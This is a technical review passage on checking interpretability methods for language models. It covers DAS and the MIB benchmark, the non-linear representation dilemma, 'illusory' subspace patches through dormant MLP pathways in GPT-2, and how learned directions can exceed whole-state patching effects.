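*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a general benchmark for interpretability methods, turns several of these ideas into a public competition. In the subspace part, entrants submit a location in the model and a way to translate the hidden state there into features. The organisers then swap a feature and check whether the output changes as a given program predicts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards. The benchmark fixes the input pairs in advance, excludes models with less than 75% accuracy on a task, and takes final scores from a private test set.

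The private set is especially useful for indirect object identification, a task in which one person in a sentence gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. Its names occur in none of the public data, so memorising particular names doesn't help a method. Other parts are less reliable. For example, the private set for multiple-choice questions about colours has only 50 examples, so each one accounts for two percentage points of the score.

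DAS performed best of the methods that Mueller and colleagues tested. Sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state with a large set of features, only a few of them active at once, gave features that did no better than individual neurons. By November 2025 one team had improved on the earlier results with two methods that use low-dimensional and non-linear projections, and Arad and colleagues call the gains significant. Whether these gains bring us closer to understanding the model's own computation depends on how much a non-linear map can do by itself.

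### The non-linear representation dilemma

It can do everything, according to Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They start from the observation that nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires straight directions. DAS rotates the hidden state, swaps some coordinates and rotates back, but any reversible function $\phi$ could take the place of the rotation:

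$$\hat h = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{coordinates of } \phi(h_{\text{base}}) \text{, some replaced by those of } \phi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

They then prove that, with no restriction on $\phi$, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text, because one could list all finite strings one after another.
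2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with freshly drawn random weights almost surely have this property, if one ignores rounding.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
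5. The network solves the task.

None of these is far-fetched, but the second can fail when a layer discards information, and the third can fail in language models whose final layer is too narrow for their vocabulary.

The proof uses the fact that there are far more real numbers than inputs. Because each layer has only countably many natural states, one can choose $\phi$ so that each coordinate of $\phi(h)$ on its own identifies the entire state, and through it the entire input. If the base is "The boy that holds the keys" and the source is "The girls near the door", swapping one coordinate produces a vector in which that coordinate identifies the source sentence and all the others identify the base sentence.

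No natural state looks like this mixture, so nothing yet determines where $\phi^{-1}$ sends it. The construction looks up the algorithm's output for this pair, which is "go", and sends the mixture to a hidden state from which the network also outputs "go". The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. There are in fact uncountably many, so each mixture can have its own and $\phi$ remains reversible. Repeating this layer by layer covers algorithms with several variables.

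Every swap now gives the predicted output, so IIA is 100%. But $\phi$, which is essentially a huge lookup table, contains the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer from some hidden state. Checking whether the patched states look natural might not reveal this. The construction picks states that the network never reaches, but they can be arbitrarily close to states it does reach, because a state near that of an ordinary plural sentence will usually also produce "go".

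An existence proof doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used reversible neural networks for $\phi$ and began with the hierarchical equality task. With linear maps, IIA collapsed in the later layers, as Geiger and colleagues had reported. With non-linear maps, IIA for the programs that compute matches was nearly perfect in every layer. So the earlier conclusion about where the network keeps its variables held only for linear maps. However, the most complex map also reached over 80% IIA in an untrained network.

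The next experiments tested Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on indirect object identification. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named in the sentence. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task, but the non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size. When the weights were random, the alignment was perfect at every size. These results go beyond the theorem, because a random network doesn't meet its fifth assumption.

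The 410-million-parameter model starts to master the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every step before and after that, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

Two results from Sutter and colleagues show that the maps have limits in practice. For the program that copies the first object in hierarchical equality, IIA stayed at about 50% even with non-linear maps. Further tests suggested that the object was still recoverable from the hidden states, so the map was probably too small. For indirect object identification, a map trained on one set of names worked on new sentences with those names but had low IIA on sentences with other names. A test set with unseen names, like MIB's, therefore offers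 some protection against maps that do the computing themselves, although a larger map trained on more data might still succeed on it.

### Does it help to insist on linear maps?

Requiring the swap to be linear helps a good deal. The formula for $\hat h$ determines where every mixture of base and source ends up, so the swap can't use a lookup table to set each result separately. A single direction in GPT-2 small has 768 adjustable numbers, and the same 768 have to work for every pair of sentences.

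Restricting swaps to linear subspaces still needs a better justification than convenience. Linear swaps find what a network uses only if the network stores its variables in linear subspaces, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Using DAS to test this hypothesis therefore presupposes it. If the hypothesis is false for some variable, a low IIA may mean only that the linear search missed the variable because it lies on a curved surface.

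The evidence on this point is mixed. Sutter and colleagues mention studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix, and one that found recurrent networks storing sequences in a thoroughly non-linear way. A two-dimensional subspace can carry the circle from one input to another, because the circle lies in a plane. But no general argument shows that every encoding has a small subspace that can carry it.

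The IIA of linear maps rises with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues are drawn to the argument that linear maps must therefore be right, but admit that they cannot make it formal. They also note that linear maps sometimes score higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that a linear map can learn a bit of the task too. They advise using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear encoding. In other cases, they say, researchers must weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, and nobody has a principled rule for doing so.

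This seems right, but the dilemma is less damaging to ordinary DAS than the slogan "any algorithm fits any network" suggests. The theorem rules out reading IIA as a property of the network alone. IIA always depends on the class of maps used, and a high IIA becomes informative when the same class, trained the same way, does badly on a random network or a control task. By that standard, we can't interpret the non-linear gains on MIB from the scores alone, since the gains might come from curved encodings that DAS misses or from computation inside the map.

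Requiring linearity does not, however, prevent the kind of success that $v$ had in the three-unit network, because that swap was entirely linear.

### When does a swap count as an intervention on the concept?

These experiments rely on the assumption that swapping the right coordinates changes only the intended concept, such as the subject's number or the country Paris is in. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how easily this assumption becomes circular, though it discusses causal models in general rather than language models.

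Sofia claims that $A$ causes $B$ and predicts that setting $B$ to 5 will leave $A$ unchanged. Omar does something that makes $B$ equal to 5, but $A$ changes as well. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on $A$ too, and she counts an attempt as valid only if $A$ stays the same. Her prediction therefore cannot fail, and it would have come true even if $B$ caused $A$.

Jørgensen and colleagues turn this into an impossibility result. They list four reasonable-looking requirements for deciding which real-world actions count as which interventions:

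- An action that has exactly the effects of an intervention counts as that intervention.
- One action doesn't count as two interventions with different effects.
- The verdict doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables doesn't count as an intervention at all.

Any rule that meets all four requirements is Sofia's rule, at least for actions that change anything. Under that rule, every causal model that fits the passive observations passes every experiment. To make a model testable by experiment, we have to drop at least one requirement. We could drop the first and accept only "perfect" interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes completely. But a model can then fail merely because some action was perfect for one variable and imperfect for another.

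DAS can lead to the same circular reasoning. Training adjusts $P$ until the swap has the effect that the program predicts, and the researcher then describes the swap as an intervention on number. If the swap fails, the researcher can say that this wasn't the number subspace and try another layer, a larger $k$ or a new random seed. Results on the training pairs therefore can't refute the claim that the swap intervenes on number. To test that claim, the researcher has to fix the subspace first and then try something that the training didn't reward, such as new names or, as in RAVEL, attributes that ought to stay the same.

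The values that go into the subspace must also satisfy what Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the abstract invariance condition. Two detailed states may share one abstract value only if they have the same later effects. Total cholesterol violates this condition because it combines one kind that raises the rate of heart disease with another that lowers it, so "raise total cholesterol" does not describe a single intervention. In another of their examples, a data scientist groups two insurance plans as "cheap", although claims succeed with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The effect of choosing a cheap plan is then undefined until someone specifies which plan, or the proportions in which the two are chosen.

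The subspace for entailment in BERT could have the same problem. Many pairs of words count as "entails", and the subspace holds the words themselves. All these pairs had the same effect on the one output that Geiger and colleagues measured, but their effects might differ on an output that depends on the particular words. "Set the relation to *entails*" would then cover many different interventions. Even for a single output, an average such as IIA can hide differences between sources, so it helps to break the score down by source and check whether "the girls" and "the keys" change the verb equally often when both are supposed to supply the value "plural".

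If a linear subspace transfers the right effect on unseen inputs, leaves other attributes alone, clearly beats the control task and the random network, and behaves the same for every source with the same value, we may say that it *can* carry the concept's effect for linear swaps and inputs like the ones tested. We still don't know whether the effect travels through the subspace without a swap, because the swap may have worked through a pathway that is normally inactive.

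## The dispute over effects that run through normally inactive pathways

In the three-unit network, a swap along $v$ worked by activating a unit that stays at zero on every natural input. Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They chose the indirect object identification task because Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced which parts of the model perform it.

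After "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the correct next word is "Mary". According to the earlier analysis by Wang's team, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write a signal to the residual stream at the last token, indicating whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence. "Name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal, attend to the other name and copy that name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads, but the team found no significant contribution from it.

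The repeated name can be in only two positions, so a single direction could carry its position. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction, $v_{\text{resid}}$, in the residual stream after layer 8, and another, $v_{\text{MLP}}$, across the 3,072 neuron values inside the layer 8 MLP. They trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third, with new names, objects and places. The base and source in each test pair differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch would make the model name John instead of Mary.

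### A direction in a layer that hardly contributes

They measured success by the logit difference. A logit is the model's raw score for a word before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the words. Without a patch, the right name leads by about 3.5 on average, or odds of 33 to 1. The measure is the fraction of this lead that a patch removes:

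$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{logit difference with the patch}}{\text{logit difference without it}}$$

At 100% the model gives the two names equal probability, and above 100% it gives the wrong name a higher probability. A negative value means the patch raised the probability of the right name relative to the wrong one.

Patching $v_{\text{MLP}}$ gave a reduction of 46.7%, but replacing all 3,072 neuron values, which includes everything along $v_{\text{MLP}}$, gave −8%. So one direction seemed to carry much of the position signal even though the layer as a whole carried none of it.

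To find out how the patch worked, Makelov and colleagues used the fact that these neurons affect the rest of the model only through the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. Their diagnostic has three steps:

1. Split the direction into $v_{\text{null}}$, its projection onto the null space of $W_{\text{out}}$ (everything that the matrix sends to zero), and the remainder, $v_{\text{read}}$.
2. Patch along $v_{\text{read}}$ alone, rescaled to length 1. Removing a part that can't affect the output should make little difference if the direction is a genuine carrier.
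3. Project the activations from ordinary sentences onto each part, and compare how well the two parts separate the two name orders.

They had to adapt the first step for the residual stream, because no direction there lies in the null space of everything downstream. Instead, they used the query matrices of three name mover heads, which together read 192 of the 768 dimensions. They also added a third direction, $v_{\text{grad}}$, found without patching. It is the gradient of the difference in these heads' attention to the two names, so that difference is most sensitive to changes along it.

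The table gives the reduction in logit difference, with the share of answers that flipped to the wrong name in brackets.

| Direction | Everything at the site | The direction | Read part alone | Null part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_{\text{MLP}}$ | −8% (0.0%) | 46.7% (4.2%) | 13.5% (0.2%) | 0% (0.0%) |
| $v_{\text{resid}}$ | 123.6% (54.8%) | 140.7% (74.8%) | 127.5% (63.1%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |
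| $v_{\text{grad}}$ | 123.6% (54.8%) | 111.5% (45.1%) | 106.5% (40.6%) | 2.2% (0.0%) |

Removing the null part reduced the effect of $v_{\text{MLP}}$ by more than two thirds, but reduced the effect of the residual directions only a little. The third step gave a consistent result, with the null part of $v_{\text{MLP}}$ separating the two name orders much better than the read part did. The read part also varied a little, so it was only approximately dormant.

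### What the diagnostic measures

A short calculation shows when removing the null part weakens a patch. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations. A patch along $v$ changes the output of the MLP by

$$(v_{\text{null}} \cdot \delta + v_{\text{read}} \cdot \delta)\; W_{\text{out}} v_{\text{read}}$$

and a patch along the rescaled read part changes it by

$$\frac{v_{\text{read}} \cdot \delta}{\lVert v_{\text{read}} \rVert^2}\; W_{\text{out}} v_{\text{read}}$$

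Both changes have the same direction and differ only in strength. The read part keeps the full effect if its share of the difference $v \cdot \delta$ equals its share of the squared length of $v$. It loses some of the effect if the null part's share of the difference is larger than its share of the squared length. The read part of $v_{\text{MLP}}$ has length 0.75, which gives it 56% of the squared length. If later layers respond roughly in proportion to the MLP's output, the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% means that the read part supplies only about 16% of the difference.

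In the three-unit network, the shares match for both $v$ and unit 3, so the rescaled test could not distinguish them. The diagnostic can single out a direction only if the next matrix reads several directions, as $W_{\text{out}}$ does with its 768 rows.

Makelov and colleagues therefore measured how much the layer 8 MLP writes along $v_{\text{grad}}$. On ordinary sentences, its output along that direction differed only slightly between the two name orders. After a patch along $v_{\text{MLP}}$, the difference was large and had the opposite sign, so the patch made the layer write a signal that it barely writes on its own.

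A larger subspace didn't remove the problem. With 100 dimensions, the trained MLP subspace gave a reduction of 62%. The reduction fell to 17% when each of the 100 basis vectors was split into a read part and a null part, and the 200-dimensional space containing all the parts was patched instead. With the same treatment, the reduction for a 100-dimensional residual subspace stayed at about 200%.

The most persuasive check used an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as the real layer's. They trained a direction on the random neurons, patched along it, and added the resulting change in the random layer's output to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference by even more than $v_{\text{MLP}}$ had. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction is better evidence of the layer's position in the model than of what it computes.

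### A direction that passes the further checks

Two measurements support $v_{\text{resid}}$ in addition to its high score. DAS trained it only on the model's answers, yet its cosine similarity with $v_{\text{grad}}$, which comes from the attention of the name mover heads, is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. Also, 91% of its length lies in the dimensions that these heads read, compared with about 50% for a random direction.

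Makelov and colleagues then checked which components write to the direction. Only the heads that the earlier analysis had identified as writing the position signal wrote different amounts for the two name orders. The direction therefore connects the known writers to the known readers, and its values separate the two name orders on unedited runs.

This success depended on an existing account of the task to identify which query matrices to use in place of the null space. Using all later heads would have made the diagnostic uninformative, because together they read the entire residual stream. The null part of $v_{\text{resid}}$ still had an effect of 13.9%, presumably because other heads read it, so "null" is only approximate here.

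### Editing a fact in a layer that may not store it

Makelov and colleagues also studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family. They took 40 pairs of facts that the model recalls correctly, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and trained an MLP direction for each pair at different layers. Patching along these directions often changed the model's answer to the one for the other fact, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. The effect disappeared when they patched only the read part of the direction, and replacing the layer's whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

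These patches are closely related to a method for changing facts permanently. ROME, by Meng and colleagues, adds a rank-one matrix, the product of a column and a row, to the output weights of one MLP:

$$W'_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} + a b^\top$$

For an activation $u$, the edit adds $(b \cdot u)\,a$ to the layer's output. Suppose a patch replaces the component of the Eiffel Tower's activation $u_A$ along $v$ with that of the Colosseum's activation $u_B$. This adds $\big((u_B - u_A) \cdot v\big)\, W_{\text{out}} v$ to the layer's output. If $a$ is this vector and $b$ is any vector with $b \cdot u_A = 1$, the weight edit has exactly the same effect as the patch at that token. The edit also applies at every other token, so the best $b$ is the one that changes the layer's output least elsewhere. With that choice, the edits changed the model's answers about as often as the patches did.

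Going from an edit to a subspace takes an approximation. Makelov and colleagues removed the activation's component along a vector $v$, using $x - (v \cdot x)\,v$, and let $v$ have any length because a unit vector proved too weak. The best vector has the form

$$v = \alpha W_{\text{out}}^{+} a + u, \qquad W_{\text{out}} u = 0$$

where $W_{\text{out}}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which finds neuron values that produce a given output. The first term makes the layer write in the direction $a$. The second has no effect on the output, so the fit can use it freely to make $v \cdot x$ respond to the same activations as the edit. In layers 20 to 35 the result was close to ROME. Without the null part, the intervention closed less than a thousandth of the gap between the new answer's original probability and 1.

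Dormant pathways may explain a puzzling result from Hase and colleagues, who found that ROME can change a fact even when it edits layers where the model does not seem to store it. An edit can work through a dormant pathway alone, so its success doesn't show where the model stores the fact. Altering the model's computation is not a defect in an editing method.

Makelov and colleagues did not rescale the read part here, so the very small score without the null part is weaker evidence than it looks. They also judged their approximation by the probability of the new answer and the overall disturbance to the layer, but did not test whether related facts changed as they should.

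### The objections of Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues responded in January 2024 that these results are discoveries about distributed representations and shouldn't be called "illusions". Still, both groups expect such directions to be common in MLPs, and Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues define the illusion effect as the difference between patching a direction and patching its read part, and by that measure they reject even unit 3, the accepted carrier in the small network. As that example showed, unit 3 fails only if the read part keeps its reduced length. The objection therefore applies to the ROME comparison but not to the GPT-2 small results in the table. It also shows that the diagnostic can't define a faithful direction by itself.

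They also argue that null-space components are to be expected. Natural inputs make a layer's activations vary in certain directions, and those directions can lie partly in the next matrix's null space. This is true, and Makelov and colleagues rely on it when they argue that the phenomenon is common, but it doesn't explain the loss for $v_{\text{MLP}}$. If a direction points exactly along the natural difference $\delta$, its read part supplies the same fraction of the difference as of the squared length, so the rescaled diagnostic finds no loss, however much of the direction lies in the null space. The direction $v_{\text{MLP}}$ is suspicious because its null part supplies most of the difference while its read part produces all of the effect.

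Wu and colleagues would also regard a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two subspaces that both carry the position signal and normally cancel each other, so that a patch along one would upset the balance. They consider this unlikely because near-perfect cancellation between strong signals should be rare, and it would have to happen in almost every MLP between two communicating components. I think the random-weight experiment is the better argument, but it doesn't rule out cancellation in this layer. Even if the signals cancel, the layer passes on almost no net information about position, so the patch's success still doesn't show that GPT-2's answer normally depends on $v_{\text{MLP}}$.

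Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They trained their own directions and got similar results, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP at layer 8. Since GPT-2 small solves over 90% of the sentences, they take the 4% to mean that the method failed to find any relevant structure. They add that the reduction in logit difference can mislead, because lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would cut the logit difference by about 50% without changing any answer.

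That is a fair warning about the measure, but the sentences in this experiment are rarely so close. Removing 46.7% of a lead of 3.5 cuts the odds from 33:1 to between 6:1 and 7:1, a substantial change even if the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues point out that several heads share the work, so changing one component often can't flip the answer. The results in the reply support them. Every layer 8 head scored 0% by itself, including heads 6 and 10, whose removal lowered the joint score most, so a score of 4% doesn't rule out a contribution from the MLP. Still, requiring a high IIA would have kept anyone from mistaking $v_{\text{MLP}}$ for the main carrier of the position signal.

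Wu and colleagues also object to drawing causal conclusions from how activations are distributed, since neurons that correlate strongly with a concept can have little effect on the model's behaviour. This is less of a problem for the case against $v_{\text{MLP}}$, which depends on patching its two parts as well as measuring their spread. The spread is also relevant because dormancy is partly a claim about how much activations vary.

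Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is much stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. A direction trained this way only has to support the trivial causal model "return the source's answer", and it may not work for any other fact. Makelov and colleagues say in the conference version that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. So the experiment shows how easily DAS can produce a misleading direction under bad conditions, but not how often it does so when properly trained. This weakness does not affect the indirect-object experiment, which used new names and an unseen template, or the algebra that turns a patch into a weight edit, which holds for any direction.

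### Why MLP neurons are riskier than the residual stream

Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions wherever an MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. For such a direction to exist, the MLP must be able to write the signal that the later component reads, and its neurons must vary with the feature in a direction that $W_{\text{out}}$ ignores.

The first is nearly guaranteed. In GPT-2 small, $W_{\text{out}}$ has full rank, so every vector in the residual stream has some combination of neuron values that produces it, even if the layer never uses that combination for the task.

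The second is plausible because each MLP reads the residual stream through which the other components communicate, and its input weights copy the feature into the neurons along with everything else. The non-linearity could destroy the feature but usually doesn't. Makelov and colleagues used linear regression to predict the residual state's coordinate along random directions from the neuron values, and it explained 71% of the variance on average. When they added or subtracted a random direction at 1% of the state's length, a classifier could tell which they had done 87% of the time. The null space of $W_{\text{out}}$ is large enough to hold this information without affecting the MLP's output. Wu and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the MLP activations carry hardly any information about name position, although swapping that information rarely changes the answer.

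Unlike an MLP, the residual stream has no large null space that all later components share. A signal can bypass an MLP by staying in the stream, but everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position has to pass through the stream. A patch there is therefore more likely to replace the signal the model is using than to add a second one beside it.

This makes effects through normally inactive pathways less likely in the residual stream, but they can still occur. Later heads can still read information from other token positions, and for any one task the relevant components read only part of the stream. The queries of the three name mover heads don't depend on 576 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so a direction could vary with name position without affecting those queries. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream and then checking the direction with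 evidence other than its effect on the output, as they did when they traced which heads write to $v_{\text{resid}}$.

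## Comparing a learned subspace with the whole hidden state

In GPT-2 small, patching the trained direction $v_{\text{resid}}$ had a larger effect than copying the entire residual state (140.7% against 123.6%). This is surprising because the entire state contains everything along that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that the extra effect in cases like this comes largely from the training objective, though their paper is a recent preprint and there seems to be no published reply yet. Another possible explanation is that DAS separated the name-position signal from other content that weakens it.

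Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect serves as a baseline for each learned subspace's effect at the same place. Let $z$ be the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. Replacing the whole base input with the source input changes $z$ by the total effect $T$, and copying the source's whole hidden state at one place into the base run changes it by $G$.

At the readout, the last layer's output at the last token, $G$ equals $T$ exactly. Only a final normalisation and the conversion into logits follow, so a run that receives the source's readout gives the source's output. Copying every position of one layer has the same result. At a single token in a middle layer, $G$ can differ from $T$ because later components also read the other positions, which still hold values from the base run. In one of the paper's examples, a movie review reads either "sweet, I cherished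 it" or "vile, I hated it". Copying the state at one of the two changed words early in the model moves the answer only about half as far as copying the whole layer.

### How a part can exceed the whole

Write $\Delta = h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}$ for the difference between the two states, and let $w$ be the gradient of $z$, which gives the rate at which $z$ changes as the state moves in each direction. Whole-state patching moves the state by $\Delta$ and so changes $z$ by about $w \cdot \Delta$. A swap along a direction $d$ of length 1 moves the state by $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$ and changes $z$ by about $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. This is the product from the three-unit network, with a local gradient in place of the fixed output weights. To average over pairs of inputs, Tanyel and Ayvaz collect everything in one matrix:

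$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top\big]$$

The mean effect of a swap along $d$ is then $d^\top M d$, and the mean effect of whole-state patching is $\operatorname{tr} M$, the sum of the diagonal entries. Both are first-order results, meaning that they ignore the curvature of $z$. (Taking the gradient halfway between the base and source states removes the second-order error for whole-state patching.)

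Because $M$ is symmetric, $d^\top M d$ takes every value between the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ and the largest, $\lambda_1$, as $d$ varies. As in the three-unit network, the effects of a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state, $\operatorname{tr} M$. A direction's effect therefore exceeds that of the whole state exactly when the effects of the remaining directions add up to a negative number, which can happen whether or not the direction isolates the concept.

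A two-dimensional example shows where the negative part comes from. Suppose the input changes only the first coordinate, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$, while the output depends equally on both, so $w = (1, 1)$. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The trace is 1, and so is the effect of a swap along $(1, 0)$, the direction in which the input actually changes the state. But the eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207. The top eigenvector is $(0.924, 0.383)$, halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$. A swap along it moves the state by $(0.854, 0.354)$, which sums to 1.207. The swap loses a little of the change in the first coordinate but gains more from the second, which the input never changes. A swap along the perpendicular direction moves the state by $(0.146, -0.354)$. Its effect is negative only because it undoes the movement in the second coordinate.

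If the gradient is instead $w = (0, 1)$, the output does not depend on the only coordinate that the input changes. Patching the whole state then has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of ½. This direction combines a disconnected direction, $\Delta$, with a dormant one, $w$, as Makelov and colleagues described. The 1.207 comes from a milder case of the same geometry.

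The size of the possible excess depends on a single angle if all pairs share one gradient direction, as they nearly do at the readout when every pair contrasts the same two answers. With $\theta$ the angle between that direction and the mean change of the state, and $\theta$ below 90 degrees,

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\operatorname{tr} M} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\Big)$$

This gives a ratio of 1.207 at 45 degrees, as in the example, and 1.5 at 60 degrees. In the three-unit network, the angle is about 72 degrees and the ratio is about 2.08. The direction $v$ only matched the effect of the whole state, so it was far from the strongest direction available. A swap from 5 into 1 along the strongest direction would give about 9.3, while the right answer is 5.

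Swapping exactly along $w$ or exactly along the mean change has the same effect as swapping the whole state, so only a direction that mixes the two can have a larger effect. A larger subspace can also exceed the whole-state effect. In the three-unit network, adding the companion direction $u$ cancelled $v$'s effect, but training can find companion directions that contribute nothing. With a shared gradient direction, the largest possible effect is the same for subspaces of every size smaller than the full state.

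### What the training objective rewards

The usual DAS loss, cross-entropy, reaches zero only when the patched model gives the source's answer a probability of 1. A language model rarely does this even when run on the source sentence itself, so training keeps rewarding a higher probability after the edit has matched the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such objectives effect-seeking. Optimizing a purely effect-seeking objective gives the top eigenvector of $M$ and a reported value of $\lambda_1$.

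A target-aimed objective is lowest when the swap produces a chosen effect. An example is the squared error $(e_i - T_i)^2$, where $e_i$ is the effect of the swap on pair $i$ and $T_i$ is that pair's total effect. This error penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. Methods such as the difference of class means don't use the effect of the swap.

To see how much the objective matters, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at the readout on 90 tasks in fourteen models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started training from the same three random directions for each loss. A separate search found a direction with an effect above $T$ in 1,124 of the 1,168 combinations of task and model they analysed. DAS with cross-entropy ended above $T$ in 1,096 of those 1,124. Its median effect was between $1.64\,T$ and $3.00\,T$, depending on the model. With the squared error, the effect's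 median distance from $T$ was 3.0%.

The angle formula also predicted well how large the excess could be. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a ratio of about 3.3. Using an angle measured on the training pairs, the formula predicted the largest effect on the test pairs with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, which compresses its final logits and fits the first-order theory less well. Tanyel and Ayvaz decided to treat it separately after seeing its results, but most of the discrepancy disappeared when they removed the compression.

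In 27 of the 28 cases where training with cross-entropy did not find a direction that exceeded $T$, although one existed, the base's answer was "ever", which the models already gave a probability of well under 1%. Lowering that probability further would have raised the log odds considerably but barely improved the cross-entropy. On indirect object identification with twenty names, no single direction exceeded $T$ in any model, because different pairs of names need different directions. With sixteen dimensions, DAS exceeded $T$ on this task in every case.

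DAS still exceeded $T$ on new examples, in all 13 cases with unseen templates for two-name indirect object identification and in 223 of 224 cases with unseen RAVEL prompts. Testing on new examples can detect a direction that is overfitted to the old ones, but a push that works equally on every name or city will still work on new examples. The excess often disappeared when the test pairs used a different grammatical construction or a sentiment template other than the training one.

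Minimizing the squared error from $T$ will find a direction whose effect is $T$ if one exists. The result therefore shows that the experimenter can set the size of a learned effect, but not that the model uses the direction that produces it.

### Effects where the whole state has none

The readout is a convenient place to test the theory, but everything that affects the answer passes through it, so results there can't show where the model computes the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore mapped 78 tasks in the six smallest models, at every second layer and in every region of the sentence. At 16,489 of the 18,221 combinations of layer and region that a change in the input could reach, cross-entropy DAS exceeded whole-state patching, by a median of $0.14\,T$.

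Copying the state at one region might understate its role, for instance if a second region holds the same information. As a more generous reference, they also measured how much each region adds when swapped together with one other region of the same layer. $G^*$ is the larger of the two values, chosen on the training pairs. $G^*$ was not significantly above zero at 4,630 of the sites, but DAS had a significant effect at 4,300 of these.

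Most of these effects were small, with a median of $0.04\,T$ and nine in ten below $0.43\,T$. They are hard to explain as whole-state effects that the test was too weak to detect, because the upper end of the confidence interval for $G^*$ was below $0.013\,T$ at nine in ten of the 4,300 sites.

Much of the effect came from changes in attention. A head gives each position a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights, so a position with a low score contributes almost nothing. If $a$ is the gradient of the score, a swap along $d$ changes the score by about $(a \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. This is the same product as before, so a direction halfway between $a$ and $\Delta$ can raise the score even when $a \cdot \Delta = 0$, meaning that the natural difference has no first-order effect on the score. If the score rises enough, the last token attends to a position that would otherwise have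 had almost no weight.

To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated each swap while holding all later attention weights at their base-run values. At the 4,300 sites, this removed 75% of the summed effect of DAS. That figure is a share of the effect, not of the sites. Whole-state patching kept 90% of its summed effect over all the sites, so holding attention fixed doesn't just disable the model. At the verb "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state moved the answer by $0.09\,T$, while swapping along the DAS direction moved it by $0.86\,T$. Holding attention fixed reduced the DAS effect to $0.09\,T$.

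These results are what we would expect if the edits activate hidden pathways of the kind Grant and colleagues warn about. But two signals that normally cancel could produce the same results, as in the dispute over GPT-2's MLP. Tanyel and Ayvaz answer that the output receives only the net effect, which whole-state patching measures. That measurement establishes how much the site contributes on these inputs, but they acknowledge that whether the cancelling signals count as real structure is a matter of interpretation.

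Their reference can also miss information that the model uses. It copies only the last token of each region and adds at most one other region, so it would miss a signal spread over three regions if the model needs all three. A $G^*$ near zero is therefore good evidence that the model sends little through the site alone, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the site at all.

Changing the loss had similar results inside the network and at the readout, except that inside the network a squared error with $T$ as its target still overshot, by a median of $0.09\,T$. This happened because most sites supply only part of $T$, but the loss trained each one to supply all of it. The same loss gave a result close to $G$ when its target was the site's own $G$. A distribution-matching objective with the source run's output as its target also produced effects at 3,720 of the 4,630 sites where the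 whole state had none.

The most convincing comparison needs no training. It leaves out indirect object identification, where the class of a sentence doesn't determine the answer. Swaps along the difference of means had 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, swaps along the average gradient had 0.93 times, and swaps along the direction halfway between these two had 2.11 times. So exceeding the effect of whole-state patching doesn't require overfitting or even a search, only a direction between what the input changes and what the rest of the model responds to.

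### Published scores, compared with the whole state

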